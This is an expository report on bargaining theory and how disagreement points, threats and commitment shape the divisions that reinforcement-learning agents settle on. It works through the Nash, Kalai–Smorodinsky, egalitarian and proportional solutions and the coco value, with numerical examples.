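# Disagreement points and bargaining power in norms learned by reinforcement agents

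## The bargaining problem, learning agents and learned norms

Bargaining theory is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It deals with parties who can gain by cooperating but want different divisions of the gain, such as employers and unions, states negotiating a tariff, or couples sharing housework. The party that loses less if talks fail usually gets more, and economists have had a precise way to represent that advantage since 1950. The same situation also arises among artificial agents that learn by trial and error. Two agents learning side by side on a task where they must divide something can settle into a regular pattern of who gets how much. This raises the questions of how the pattern changes when one agent would lose less from failing to agree, and how to judge the result.

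The modern theory starts with *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), a short paper that the mathematician John Nash first wrote as an undergraduate for a course in international economics. It considers two people who can collaborate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. Having more than one option makes this difficult, because each person has a favourite.

### The problem and its parts

Two agents, A and B, can share 10 units of something if they agree on how to divide it. If they don't agree, A gets 4 and B gets 0. A might have a smaller job available that it must turn down to work with B, while B has no alternative.

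A party's fallback is what it gets without an agreement. The disagreement point, written d, is the list of all parties' fallbacks, so here d = (4, 0). The feasible set is every payoff pair the two parties can reach by agreement, which here means every pair of non-negative payoffs that add up to at most 10. A bargaining problem consists only of the feasible set and the disagreement point.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, shows how an analyst would model a real negotiation as a bargaining problem, using the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating over the country's tariff on European goods. The analyst lists the possible agreements (here, tariff rates), works out what happens if talks collapse (the old tariff stays and the country does not join), and estimates what each outcome is worth to each side. Kıbrıs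 also points out that an agreement needs everybody's consent, whereas any single party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing.

Because either party can refuse a deal, A will not accept less than 4, which it can get by walking away, and B will not accept less than 0. A plausible deal is also efficient (or Pareto optimal), meaning that no other feasible agreement makes one party better off without making another worse off. Splitting only 9 of the 10 units, for example, is inefficient. The divisions that meet both conditions range from 4 for A and 6 for B to 10 for A and 0 for B.

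The length of that line is the surplus, the amount agreement yields beyond the sum of the fallbacks. Here it is 10 − (4 + 0) = 6 units. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* describes the surplus in a used-car sale in terms of reservation prices, as the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take.

*A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) is about artificial negotiators and uses the term "disagreement payoff" for what this report calls a fallback.

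A surplus can also come from trade, without a shared stock of goods to divide. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have no money, only belongings that each values differently. If they do not trade, each keeps what he has. If Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, Bill gains 12 points on his own scale and Jack gains 5 on his.

Those points are utilities, numbers that measure how much an outcome is worth to a person. Nash derived them from choices between gambles. Suppose someone prefers a Cadillac to a Buick and a Buick to nothing, and finds a sure Buick exactly as good as a 70 percent chance of the Cadillac. If nothing has a utility of 0 and the Cadillac has a utility of 1, the Buick has a utility of 0.7. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, so we can't conclude from Bill's 12 and Jack's 5 that Bill did better out of the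 trade. Adding up two people's fallbacks only makes sense with some common measure. The example of the 10 units assumes such a measure, because its units work like money and each further unit is worth the same to whichever agent receives it.

Nash idealised the bargainers as highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes, but a learning program starts with none of these traits.

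### The demand game

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) describes two ways to predict the outcome of a bargaining problem. The first lays down general properties that any reasonable outcome should have and deduces the outcome from them, which leads to formulas that pick a single division. The second models the negotiation move by move as a game in which nobody can make a binding promise. The second approach suits learning agents better because it gives them a game to play.

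The simplest such game is the Nash demand game. A and B each name a demand at the same moment, without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each gets what it asked for and any remainder goes to waste. If they add up to more than 10, both get their fallbacks. Suppose the only demands on offer are 4, 5 and 6. The payoffs are then as follows, with A's first:

| | B demands 4 | B demands 5 | B demands 6 |
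|---|---|---|---|
| **A demands 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **A demands 5** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 4, 0 |
| **A demands 6** | 6, 4 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |

Play might settle at a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Nash proved in his doctoral thesis that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, if players may randomise. His fellow student Harold Kuhn says in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) that the proof was complete by page 6 of the 27-page thesis.

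Leaving randomised choices aside, this game has three equilibria. In the first, A demands 6 and B demands 4. A would get less by asking for less, and B would drop to 0 by asking for more, because the total would pass 10, so neither has a reason to change its demand. The same reasoning holds when both demand 5. In the third, A demands 4 and B demands 6. B again has no reason to change, and A cannot improve because asking for more than 4 breaks the deal and returns A to its fallback, which is also 4. No other cell is an equilibrium. If the demands total less than 10, one of the agents could ask for more and get it, and if they total more than 10, B could get more than 0 by asking for less.

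The third equilibrium is weaker than the others because A neither gains nor loses by moving away from it, whereas B would lose everything. LaCroix and O'Connor (2022), in *Power by Association*, study the same three-demand game and get three equilibria on the condition that both fallbacks lie below the lowest demand. A's fallback of 4 equals the lowest demand, and if it were any higher, an equilibrium would disappear. In the version in O'Connor (2019), *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, the demands are 3, 5 and 7, and both players get 0 if they ask for too much. If A had a fallback of 4 in that game, it would no longer accept 3 against B's 7, since it could get 4 by making the deal fail.

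Allowing more demands creates more equilibria. If the two players can demand any amount, every exact division of the 10 units that gives A at least 4 is an equilibrium, so the game by itself rules out few divisions. There are also equilibria with no deal. If both players demand all 10 units, neither can gain by lowering its demand alone, because the other's demand leaves nothing to collect.

### How a reinforcement learner finds a demand

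A reinforcement learner is an agent that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Its policy is its current rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) matches these terms to those of game theory. A payoff is a reward, a randomised strategy is a policy, and the disagreement point is the reward each agent receives if cooperation fails. Garrido-Merchán adds that designers have to specify the disagreement point but usually leave it implicit. A programmer who decides what reward agents receive when they do not cooperate may therefore have set the disagreement point without having heard of bargaining theory.

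Cross-learning is one of the simplest learning rules. The agent picks an action according to its current probabilities and receives a reward u between 0 and 1. It then raises the probability p of that action by α × u × (1 − p), where α is a small step size, and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion so that the total stays at 1.

Suppose A starts out demanding 4, 5 and 6 with probability one third each. Rewards are payoffs divided by 10, and α is 0.1. If A demands 6 and B demands 4, A's reward is 0.6. The probability that A demands 6 next time rises by 0.1 × 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.04, to about 0.373, and the probabilities of demanding 4 and 5 each fall to about 0.313. The update makes A slightly more likely to repeat a rewarded demand, without A inferring anything about B.

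Under this rule, any reward above zero makes an action more likely, even a poor reward. Over many rounds, the actions with higher rewards come to dominate because each reward raises their probability by more. If the steps are very small, the learner's probabilities approximately follow the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which the probability of an action grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff of the current mixture. Larger systems replace the list of probabilities with a neural network and may train a second network to estimate how good a position is, but they too shift behaviour toward actions that have brought higher rewards. They also have to keep trying actions that look second-best, since an agent that never demands 6 cannot find out what reward that demand would bring.

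In self-play, the same learning algorithm controls both A and B, either as one policy that plays both seats or as separate policies that learn at the same time. The seats differ in the example, so a single policy would need to know which seat it is in to act differently as A and as B.

Self-play gives a learner a ready supply of opponents, but it removes the fixed target that a lone learner has. If B's behaviour is fixed, A faces an ordinary learning problem with a best answer, but that answer changes once B is learning too. A flat reward curve therefore doesn't necessarily mean that two learners have settled. Garrido-Merchán simulated the replicator equation for rock-paper-scissors, starting from 40 percent rock, 35 percent paper and 25 percent scissors. After fifty thousand small steps, the player was still circling the equilibrium of one third each without getting any closer, and its average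 reward had been zero throughout. The better check is to hold the other agents fixed and measure how much one agent could gain by switching to its best reply.

### Learned norms and payoff-stable divisions

A learned norm is a pattern of division that learning agents settle on and keep to. "Convention" means the same thing here. A single agreement at 6 and 4 could be luck, but if A and B keep agreeing on 6 and 4 while both are still free to learn, they have a learned norm. In a larger population, an agent's demand depends on its position, so an agent with a fallback of 4 demands 6 and an agent with a fallback of 0 demands 4, even if the two have never met.

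LaCroix and O'Connor use "convention" in roughly the sense of the philosopher David Lewis, for behaviour, such as driving on one side of the road, that helps people coordinate and lasts because nobody wants to switch given what the others do. They reasonably concede that models of this kind are probably too simple to capture human normative behaviour. People internalise norms, as O'Connor describes, and come to think they ought to comply whether or not anyone would punish them. An agent that demands 4 because demanding 5 is no longer rewarded need not have any such sense of obligation. "Norm" in the phrase "learned norm" therefore describes what the agents regularly do and does not imply approval of it.

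A division is payoff-stable if no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. This is the demand game's equilibrium test applied to a division. In the running example, 6–4, 5–5 and 4–6 are all payoff-stable, though 4–6 is stable only because A's alternatives tie.

Learned norms and payoff-stable divisions often coincide, but they can differ. Suppose A demands 5, B demands 4, and A stopped experimenting before it ever tried 6 against this partner. The pattern may persist indefinitely, wasting one unit every round that A could get by demanding 6. A division can also be payoff-stable but never arise, because no learner starts near it. The test for payoff stability considers only one agent changing its demand at a time. Two agents who each demand everything therefore pass it, even though they reach no deal and would both do better if they lowered their demands together.

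### Two questions about unequal learners

O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, takes up the philosopher Charles Mills's distinction between theories of how actual social contracts came about and theories of what would make one justified. Bargaining theory has a similar divide. Kıbrıs notes that a rule for dividing the surplus can be read as a description of what bargainers will get, to be tested against real negotiations, or as a prescription such as an arbitrator might give. The two readings are easy to confuse. Nash presented his solution as what rational bargainers should expect to get, and in the same paper called their agreements "fair bargains".

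The descriptive question is which division agents like A and B reach when they learn from unequal positions. Three divisions are payoff-stable, so stability alone does not determine which one they will find. Mathematics can help answer this question, and so can experiments that train the agents many times with different fallbacks and record the splits.

Whether the division they reach is fair is a different question, and Nash's definition of the bargaining problem leaves out some of what people might want to know before answering it. Two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point count as the same problem, even if they differ in every other respect. Kıbrıs reports that this feature, known as welfarism, has drawn criticism. For example, A might have saved its fallback of 4 over many years, or taken it from B the week before and left B with nothing, but the disagreement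 point is d = (4, 0) in both cases.

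## How bargaining solutions use each side's fallback

In the demand game, every exact division that leaves both agents at or above their fallbacks can be an equilibrium. Economists select one of these divisions with a bargaining solution, a rule that picks one agreement for each bargaining problem. The best-known solutions differ in how they use the disagreement point. Three subtract each party's fallback from its payoff, another divides the payoff by the fallback, and the simplest doesn't use the fallbacks.

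In most of what follows, A and B still share 10 units, but B now has a fallback of 2, so the disagreement point is d = (4, 2) and the surplus is 4 units.

### The Nash solution

The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. If A gets x units and B gets 10 − x, the product is

(x − 4) × (10 − x − 2) = (x − 4)(8 − x).

The product is 3 when A gets 5 or 7 and reaches its maximum of 4 when A gets 6, so the solution is (6, 4). Each party gets its fallback plus half of the surplus. With 10 units to divide, A's payoff is always (10 + A's fallback − B's fallback) / 2, so raising A's fallback by one unit raises A's payoff by half a unit and lowers B's by the same amount.

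The Nash bargaining solution subtracts each person's fallback utility from their utility under an agreement. Nash's 1950 formula has no separate term d for the fallback because he set the zero of each person's utility scale at the outcome without cooperation, so every utility in the formula is already a gain over the fallback.

It is not obvious why anyone should multiply gains. Nash's reason was that no other rule satisfies four axioms, meaning properties that a solution must have in every bargaining problem:

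- Efficiency: the agreement wastes nothing, as when A and B divide all 10 units.
- Symmetry: if the problem stays the same when the parties swap places, they get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility scale does not change the agreement itself.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some possible agreements disappear but the chosen one remains, and d stays the same, the choice does not change.

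In an example with a curved frontier, A and B share one pie. A's utility is its share x, and B's is √(1 − x), so B values its first slice more than later ones. Both fallbacks are 0. The product of their utilities, x√(1 − x), is largest at x = 2/3, where A's utility is 0.667 and B's is 0.577.

Scale invariance lets us multiply A's utilities by 1.5 and B's by 1.732, which puts this agreement at (1, 1). In the new units, no feasible pair of payoffs adds up to more than 2. If one did, a small step from (1, 1) towards it would give a product above 1, and (1, 1) would not be the maximum. Suppose the parties could instead reach any pair adding up to 2 or less. This larger problem is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency together require (1, 1). That agreement is still available in the real problem, so by independence it must remain the choice. Any rule that satisfies the four axioms therefore picks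 the agreement with the largest product.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

The last step of the proof uses independence, the axiom that critics have disputed most. Suppose both fallbacks are 0 and the parties, A and B, can reach the payoff pairs (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7.5, 7.5), or any lottery among them. The Nash solution is (7.5, 7.5). If (10, 7) also becomes available, the Nash solution moves there, because the product of the payoffs rises from 56.25 to 70. B's payoff drops from 7.5 to 7, even though, for any payoff A might get, B can now get at least as much as before.

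Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence with individual monotonicity, an axiom that rules this out. It requires that a party not end up with less when the feasible set grows and the other party's best possible payoff stays the same. Only one solution satisfies this axiom together with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts from each party's ideal payoff, the most it could get in an agreement that the other party would still accept. It selects the efficient agreement that gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. After the new option appears in the example above, the solution gives each party about 7.69, so both benefit. The philosopher David Gauthier later built a theory of morality on a related solution.

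With 10 units to divide and fallbacks d = (4, 2), A's ideal payoff is 8, because B would refuse less than 2, and B's ideal payoff is 6. Each could gain at most 4 over its fallback. Giving each half of that gain yields (6, 4), the same as the Nash solution.

The disagreement point is the baseline for each party's gain here, and it also limits the other party's ideal payoff. Kıbrıs mentions a variant by Kalai and Robert Rosenthal that defines a party's ideal as its best payoff among all feasible agreements, including ones the other party would refuse. In that variant, the disagreement point is only the baseline for gains.

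The Nash solution always gives each of two parties at least half of that party's largest possible gain, though it doesn't require the two fractions to be equal. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026), which measures how far apart different solutions can lie, uses this fact.

### Equal gains, equal relative gains and the equal split

The egalitarian solution gives each party the same gain over its fallback and makes that gain as large as possible. It uses the fallbacks once, subtracting them from the payoffs to calculate the gains. With d = (4, 2), each party gains 2, so this solution also gives (6, 4).

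The egalitarian solution is not scale invariant, because comparing A's gain with B's requires a common unit. Kıbrıs illustrates this with the European Union and the candidate country negotiating over a tariff rate t. If the Union's payoff is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, all three solutions set the tariff at 1/2. Doubling the Union's payoffs doesn't change its preferences, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions stay at 1/2. But because each of the Union's gains now counts for twice as much, the egalitarian tariff rises to 2/3, which is worse for the Union. The egalitarian solution does, however, satisfy a stronger form of monotonicity than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. No party loses when the feasible set grows, regardless of how anyone's ideal payoff changes.

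Two further solutions go back to work by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf in 1979. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025) uses both as candidate predictions for how simulated firms divide profits. One of them, equal relative gains, is the efficient agreement that multiplies every party's fallback by the same factor. With d = (4, 2), the fallbacks add up to 6, so dividing a total of 10 multiplies each by 10/6 and gives about (6.67, 3.33). A gets twice as much as B because A's fallback is twice as large.

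Dividing by the fallback greatly reduces the share of a side whose fallback is small. If B's fallback were 0, as in the previous section's example, any multiple of it would also be 0, so A would get all 10 units. If both fallbacks were 0, the rule would not determine a split.

The proportional split also depends on where the utility scale starts. Suppose A has 2 units of savings that it keeps whether or not the parties agree. Counting them raises A's fallback to 6 and the total to 12. The factor falls to 1.5 and A ends with 9, which includes 7 of the 10 units being divided, compared with 6.67 when the savings are left out. The Nash solution gives A 6 of the 10 units in either case. Feldman (2006) argues that comparing proportional gains requires a natural reference point on each party's scale, which he calls basis utility. Money profits have an obvious zero, but the utilities that Nash derived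 from gambles do not.

The equal split gives both parties the same payoff, here (5, 5), and does not depend on d. At d = (4, 2), both parties do better than their fallbacks. At d = (6, 1), however, A would turn down 5 units because it can get 6 alone, and the surplus of 3 would go unrealised unless the parties found another division. With 10 units, the equal split fails this way whenever one party's fallback is above 5.

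One possible repair is to choose the most equal division that both parties would accept. At d = (6, 1) that is (6, 4), which gives A nothing beyond its fallback. The fallback then sets a minimum share and has no effect unless it exceeds half of the total.

| Solution | How d enters | d = (4, 2) | d = (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Subtract each fallback, then maximise the product of gains | 6, 4 | 7.5, 2.5 |
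| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Subtract each fallback; d also limits each party's ideal | 6, 4 | 7.5, 2.5 |
| Egalitarian | Subtract each fallback, then equalise the gains | 6, 4 | 7.5, 2.5 |
| Equal relative gains | Divide each payoff by the fallback, then equalise the ratios | 6.67, 3.33 | 8.57, 1.43 |
| Equal split | Not used | 5, 5 | 5, 5 (A refuses) |

### When the frontier is curved

The first three solutions agree in the table because every unit that A gives up is worth one unit to B. They differ in the pie example, where B's utility is √(1 − x).

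When both fallbacks are 0, the Nash solution gives A 0.667 of the pie. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 0.618, because each side's highest possible utility is 1 and the solution therefore requires x = √(1 − x). The egalitarian solution gives the same division as Kalai–Smorodinsky because the two sides' highest possible utilities are equal.

Garrido-Merchán uses this case to show the effect of risk aversion. B's square-root utility means B would prefer a sure half of the pie to a coin toss for the whole. If B were indifferent to risk, like A, both solutions would give each party half. The example's heading in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, that one axiom punishes risk aversion and another protects it, overstates the contrast. B gets 0.382 of the pie under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which is more than the Nash solution's 0.333 but still well below half. Kıbrıs reports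 that under both solutions a party generally benefits when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Garrido-Merchán also writes that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives up scale invariance, but it keeps that axiom and gives up independence.

If A's fallback rises from 0 to 0.3, A will accept only agreements that give it at least 0.3 of the pie, so the two are bargaining over the remaining 0.7. B's utility over that remainder is the same square-root curve, scaled down. Because both solutions are scale invariant, A's earlier shares of the whole pie now apply to the 0.7. A gets 0.3 plus two thirds of 0.7, or about 0.767, under the Nash solution, and 0.3 plus 0.618 of 0.7, or about 0.73, under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

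| Solution | A's share, fallback 0 | A's share, fallback 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.733 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.775 |
| Equal split of utility | 0.618 | 0.618 |

The shortcut doesn't work for the egalitarian solution, which depends on the size of the units. A's share, x, satisfies x − 0.3 = √(1 − x). The egalitarian solution rewards A's better fallback more than the other solutions in this table do. The equal split gives both parties a utility of 0.618 in both columns, and A accepts because that is more than its fallback of 0.3.

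The variant with unrestricted ideals separates the two ways in which d produces the Kalai–Smorodinsky increase. When A's fallback is 0.3, this variant gives A about 0.69. The rise from 0.618 to 0.69 comes from measuring A's gain from a higher starting point. The further rise to 0.733 comes from B's lower ideal, since B's ideal can no longer be an agreement that leaves A with nothing.

### Why a better fallback never hurts

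A's payoff rose or stayed the same each time its fallback rose. Thomson (1987) examined whether this holds generally in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*. Disagreement-point monotonicity means that raising one party's fallback, with the feasible set and all other fallbacks unchanged, never lowers that party's payoff. The economist Bossert motivates the property by saying that such a party "should at least not lose", and credits Thomson with proving that the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions satisfy it.

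With two parties, raising A's fallback while B's stays fixed cannot move the Nash solution to an outcome that is worse for A, because it reduces A's small gains by a larger proportion than its large ones. Suppose A and B divide 10 units and each has a fallback of 2, so d = (2, 2). The Nash solution is (5, 5), where the product of gains is 3 × 3 = 9. At (4, 6), which is worse for A, the product is 2 × 4 = 8. If A's fallback rises to 3, A's gain shrinks by a third at (5, 5), from 3 to 2, and by half at (4, 6), from 2 to 1. B's gains stay the same. The products are now 6 and 4, so (4, 6) is further behind than before.

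No agreement that gives A less than the old solution did had a larger product before, and raising A's fallback cuts the products of these agreements by a larger proportion than it cuts the old solution's product, so none of them can be the new solution. If A's new fallback is higher than its old payoff, A also ends up better off, because it will not accept less than its fallback. In this example, the new Nash solution gives A 5.5.

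Under the egalitarian solution, a rise in A's fallback makes A's gain at the old agreement smaller than B's, so the agreement must move in A's favour to make the gains equal again. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its possible gain. A rise in A's fallback lowers A's fraction at the old agreement. It also lowers B's ideal payoff, the most B could hope for, which raises B's fraction. The agreement must therefore move towards A to make the fractions equal again.

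A better fallback does not always help. In Nash's barter example, Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, for a product of 56. Suppose Bill would get a prize worth 1 point if they didn't trade. The products drop to 55 and 52, so the original trade is still the best. The solution doesn't change until the prize is worth more than 2 points. At 4 points, Bill and Jack would toss a coin for the ball.

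Thomson also considered a stronger property, that the party whose fallback rises is the only one to gain. With two parties this follows from efficiency, because one can do better only at the other's expense. With three or more, the best-known solutions do not generally have the property, so another party may also gain when one party's fallback rises.

The Nash solution can also be derived by replacing independence with an axiom about how the solution responds to changes in the disagreement point d. When d = (4, 2), the Nash solution is (6, 4). If A and B first sign an interim deal that guarantees each of them half of their gain, d moves to (5, 3), but the Nash solution is still (6, 4). *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* uses this property as its main axiom, requiring that the solution stay the same when d moves part of the way towards it.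 The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lacks this property. In the pie example with both fallbacks at 0, the same kind of interim deal would raise A's final share from 0.618 to about 0.64, so A would have a reason to propose the deal and B would have a reason to refuse it.

The egalitarian solution also passes the interim-deal test. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) includes a version of that test among the axioms that characterize the egalitarian solution and its weighted versions. It also includes a strict form of monotonicity, under which a party's payoff must fall whenever another party's fallback rises. The equal split satisfies only the weak form of monotonicity, because its payoffs don't depend on d and so can't fall when d changes.

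### Rational agreement or fair agreement

Each axiom, like a solution, can be read as a prediction or as an arbitrator's prescription. An axiom may be convincing as a claim about rational agreement but doubtful as a claim about fairness.

Efficiency is easy to defend both as a prediction about rational parties and as a standard for arbitrators, because neither has a reason to choose a wasteful deal. Particular agents can still be inefficient. For example, two learners might keep demanding 5 and 4 out of 10, which leaves 1 unclaimed.

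The symmetry axiom can be read as an assumption about bargaining skill or as a fairness requirement, and the two readings need different support. Nash wrote that the axiom expresses "equality of bargaining skill". Evidence that one party negotiates better undermines that justification, and economists then use a weighted Nash solution that favours the stronger bargainer. As a fairness requirement, symmetry means that parties in identical positions should get the same, however well they negotiate, so evidence of unequal skill doesn't count against it.

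Nash defends independence by arguing that if two rational people would choose a certain bargain from a large set, they should be willing to promise not to look for agreements outside a smaller set that contains it. That promise would turn the large problem into the small one without changing the result. Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, accepts independence as a criterion of rational individual choice but finds it hard to see it as a requirement of fair arbitration. He quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who thinks that treating Nash's axioms as criteria for fair arbitration misunderstands Nash's motives. B's drop from 7.5 to 7 in the earlier example supports their doubt, since an arbitrator would have to tell B to take less because the parties now have more options.

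Individual monotonicity avoids that result and has also been defended in both ways. Kalai and Smorodinsky introduced their axioms as ones that "describe the behavior of players". *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives the fairness argument that someone with better options should end up better off. That principle is disputable because it rewards a party for a high ideal payoff it may have done nothing to earn.

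Scale invariance is a real restriction on an arbitrator, though it seems a technicality when the aim is to predict an agreement, because the numbers on a utility scale are arbitrary. Mariotti imagines an arbitrator deciding how long two neighbours may practise, one on the trumpet and the other on the drums. Mariotti thinks that if the arbitrator knew playing meant twice as much to the trumpeter, this should affect the decision. But arbitrators rarely have such information, and a scale-invariant rule lets them decide without it.

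Mariotti argues that the Nash solution is fair without assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under a principle named after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen, a division is unfair if another feasible division would be better for both parties, either as it stands or after swapping who gets which payoff. For example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to one of Mariotti's problems gives gains of about (0.78, 0.69). The gains (0.725, 0.8) are also feasible, and swapping them gives (0.8, 0.725), which is better for both parties. Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that never picks an unfair division in this sense. An arbitrator who does not know how the parties' utilities compare can therefore use the Nash solution without risking such a division.

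Game models, as well as the axioms, support the Nash solution as a prediction. Kıbrıs recounts that in 1953 Nash modified the demand game so that incompatible demands do not always fail. As their failure becomes certain, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution, which narrows the ordinary demand game's many equilibria to one. Eric van Damme later studied a game in which each party proposes a whole bargaining solution and the possible payoffs shrink while the proposals conflict. For a large class of solutions, the only equilibrium is for both parties to propose the Nash solution. Simpler agents can also reach it. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) derives the Nash solution as the long-run convention in one model of agents who make occasional mistakes. It derives a more equal division when agents deviate only in directions that could benefit them.

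These results mostly assume that parties can mix agreements, by lottery or by taking turns, so that the feasible set is convex. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) proposes a further rationality axiom that makes no difference under that assumption. When the assumption fails, both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions violate the axiom. It fails for an agent that can only demand 4, 5 or 6 units and has no way to coordinate on a lottery.

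Disagreement-point monotonicity is hard to fault as a prediction, since a party with a better fallback can refuse more offers. As a fairness requirement, its weak form is so undemanding that even the equal split meets it. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all subtract each party's fallback from its payoff, and that step needs a moral defence. Mariotti's arbitrator compares gains above the fallbacks, so when d = (4, 2) the arbitrator credits A with 4 units and B with 2 before judging whether the division is fair.

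## Threats, outside options, patience and other kinds of bargaining power

In the examples so far, A and B come to the talks with fixed fallbacks, and a better fallback usually brings a larger payoff. Negotiators can also gain from being able to hurt the other side, leave for another option, wait, or speak first. People call all of these bargaining power, which here means any feature of a party's position or ability that moves the agreement in its favour. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) complained that the phrase wrongly suggests that strength, wealth or intelligence always helps. For instance, a government too weak to collect its own taxes may get foreign assistance that donors would deny a stronger one. It is useful to separate these sources of advantage because they affect different parts of the theory. A threat moves the disagreement point d, for example, while patience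 changes how the parties divide the surplus without moving d.

### Threats

Suppose A and B have 10 units to share and will each get 2 if they part peacefully. The surplus is 6 and the Nash solution is (5, 5). Now suppose A commits in advance to sabotaging B's work if the talks fail, which would leave A with 1 and B with −3. The disagreement point becomes (1, −3) and the surplus grows to 12. Each party gets its fallback plus 6, so the Nash solution is (7, 3).

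A would lose 1 unit by carrying out the sabotage but gains 2 by threatening it. As before, the division depends only on the gap between the fallbacks. Sabotage would lower A's fallback by 1 and B's by 5, which widens the gap from 0 to 4. The rule that a better fallback never hurts still applies, because it assumes the other party's fallback stays fixed.

A threat here is an action a party commits to take if talks fail, chosen for its effect on the disagreement point. In 1953 Nash extended his theory to cover such actions. Each party first commits to what it will do if there is no agreement, and the two then bargain from the resulting disagreement point. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe the first stage as strictly competitive, because each party gains only what the other loses in the final division. The stage may have several equilibria,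 but they all lead to the same agreement.

If B can sabotage A in the same way and the damage adds up, both will threaten it. Each fallback is then 2 − 1 − 5 = −4, and the division returns to (5, 5), but a breakdown would now leave each party 6 units worse off than it would have without the threats. Neither has reason to drop its threat alone, because the other would then get 7.

### Why a threat needs commitment

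Once the talks have failed, A gets 1 from sabotage and 2 from leaving in peace, so a self-interested A would leave. B can work this out, and will bargain as if the disagreement point were still (2, 2). Game theorists exclude such empty threats by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is still its best option at every point the game could reach.

Nash's theory of threats has to assume that threats are binding. In the Nobel seminar by Kuhn and colleagues, John Harsanyi defined a cooperative game as one where players can make both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, points out that committing to a threat is in principle voluntary, and extends the model so that players also choose whether to commit.

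Schelling examined how a bargainer can make a commitment believable. In his example, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract. A could similarly deposit 2 units with someone who keeps them if the talks fail and A does not carry out the sabotage. Backing down would then leave A with 0 and sabotage would leave it with 1, so B has to take the threat seriously. Schelling noted that the seller can look for the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer. B could likewise try to pay the holder of the deposit to release A.

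Reputation is a more ordinary way to bind oneself. A union that negotiates with many employers can point out that backing down in one place would weaken its position everywhere else, an argument that an employer with one plant and one union cannot make. Repetition seems to make commitment easier in general. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, study repeated games in which the players can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem than in Nash's one-off setting.

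Unlike A's sabotage, the house buyer's bet leaves the seller's fallback unchanged and only fixes the buyer's demand. If A could make a final, binding demand of 7.9 when d = (2, 2), B would take the remaining 2.1, because refusing would leave it with only 2. A would get nearly all of the surplus without changing d. The tactic is risky if both sides can use it. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, each able to sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. If both sign, they may be stuck with incompatible demands and no sale.

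### The coco value

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai found a short way to calculate what threats are worth when the parties can sign binding agreements and pay each other. It starts from the game the parties would play without an agreement. In the sabotage example, suppose they face these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B cooperates | B works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A works alone** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |
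| **A sabotages** | 1, −3 | 1, −3 |

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) splits any such game into a cooperative part and a competitive part, which add up to the original game. In the cooperative part, each player receives half of the cell's total. In the competitive part, A receives half of the difference between A's payoff and B's, and B receives the negative of that amount. A's coco value (short for cooperative–competitive) is the best result in the cooperative part plus the amount A can guarantee itself in the competitive part.

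The highest total is 10, so the cooperative part is worth 5 to each player. A's payoffs in the competitive part are these:

| | B cooperates | B works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0 | −3 |
| **A works alone** | 3 | 0 |
| **A sabotages** | 2 | 2 |

A can guarantee 2 by choosing sabotage, and B can hold A to 2 by working alone. The coco value is therefore (5 + 2, 5 − 2) = (7, 3), the same as the Nash solution with threats. Without the sabotage row, A could guarantee only 0 and the value would be (5, 5).

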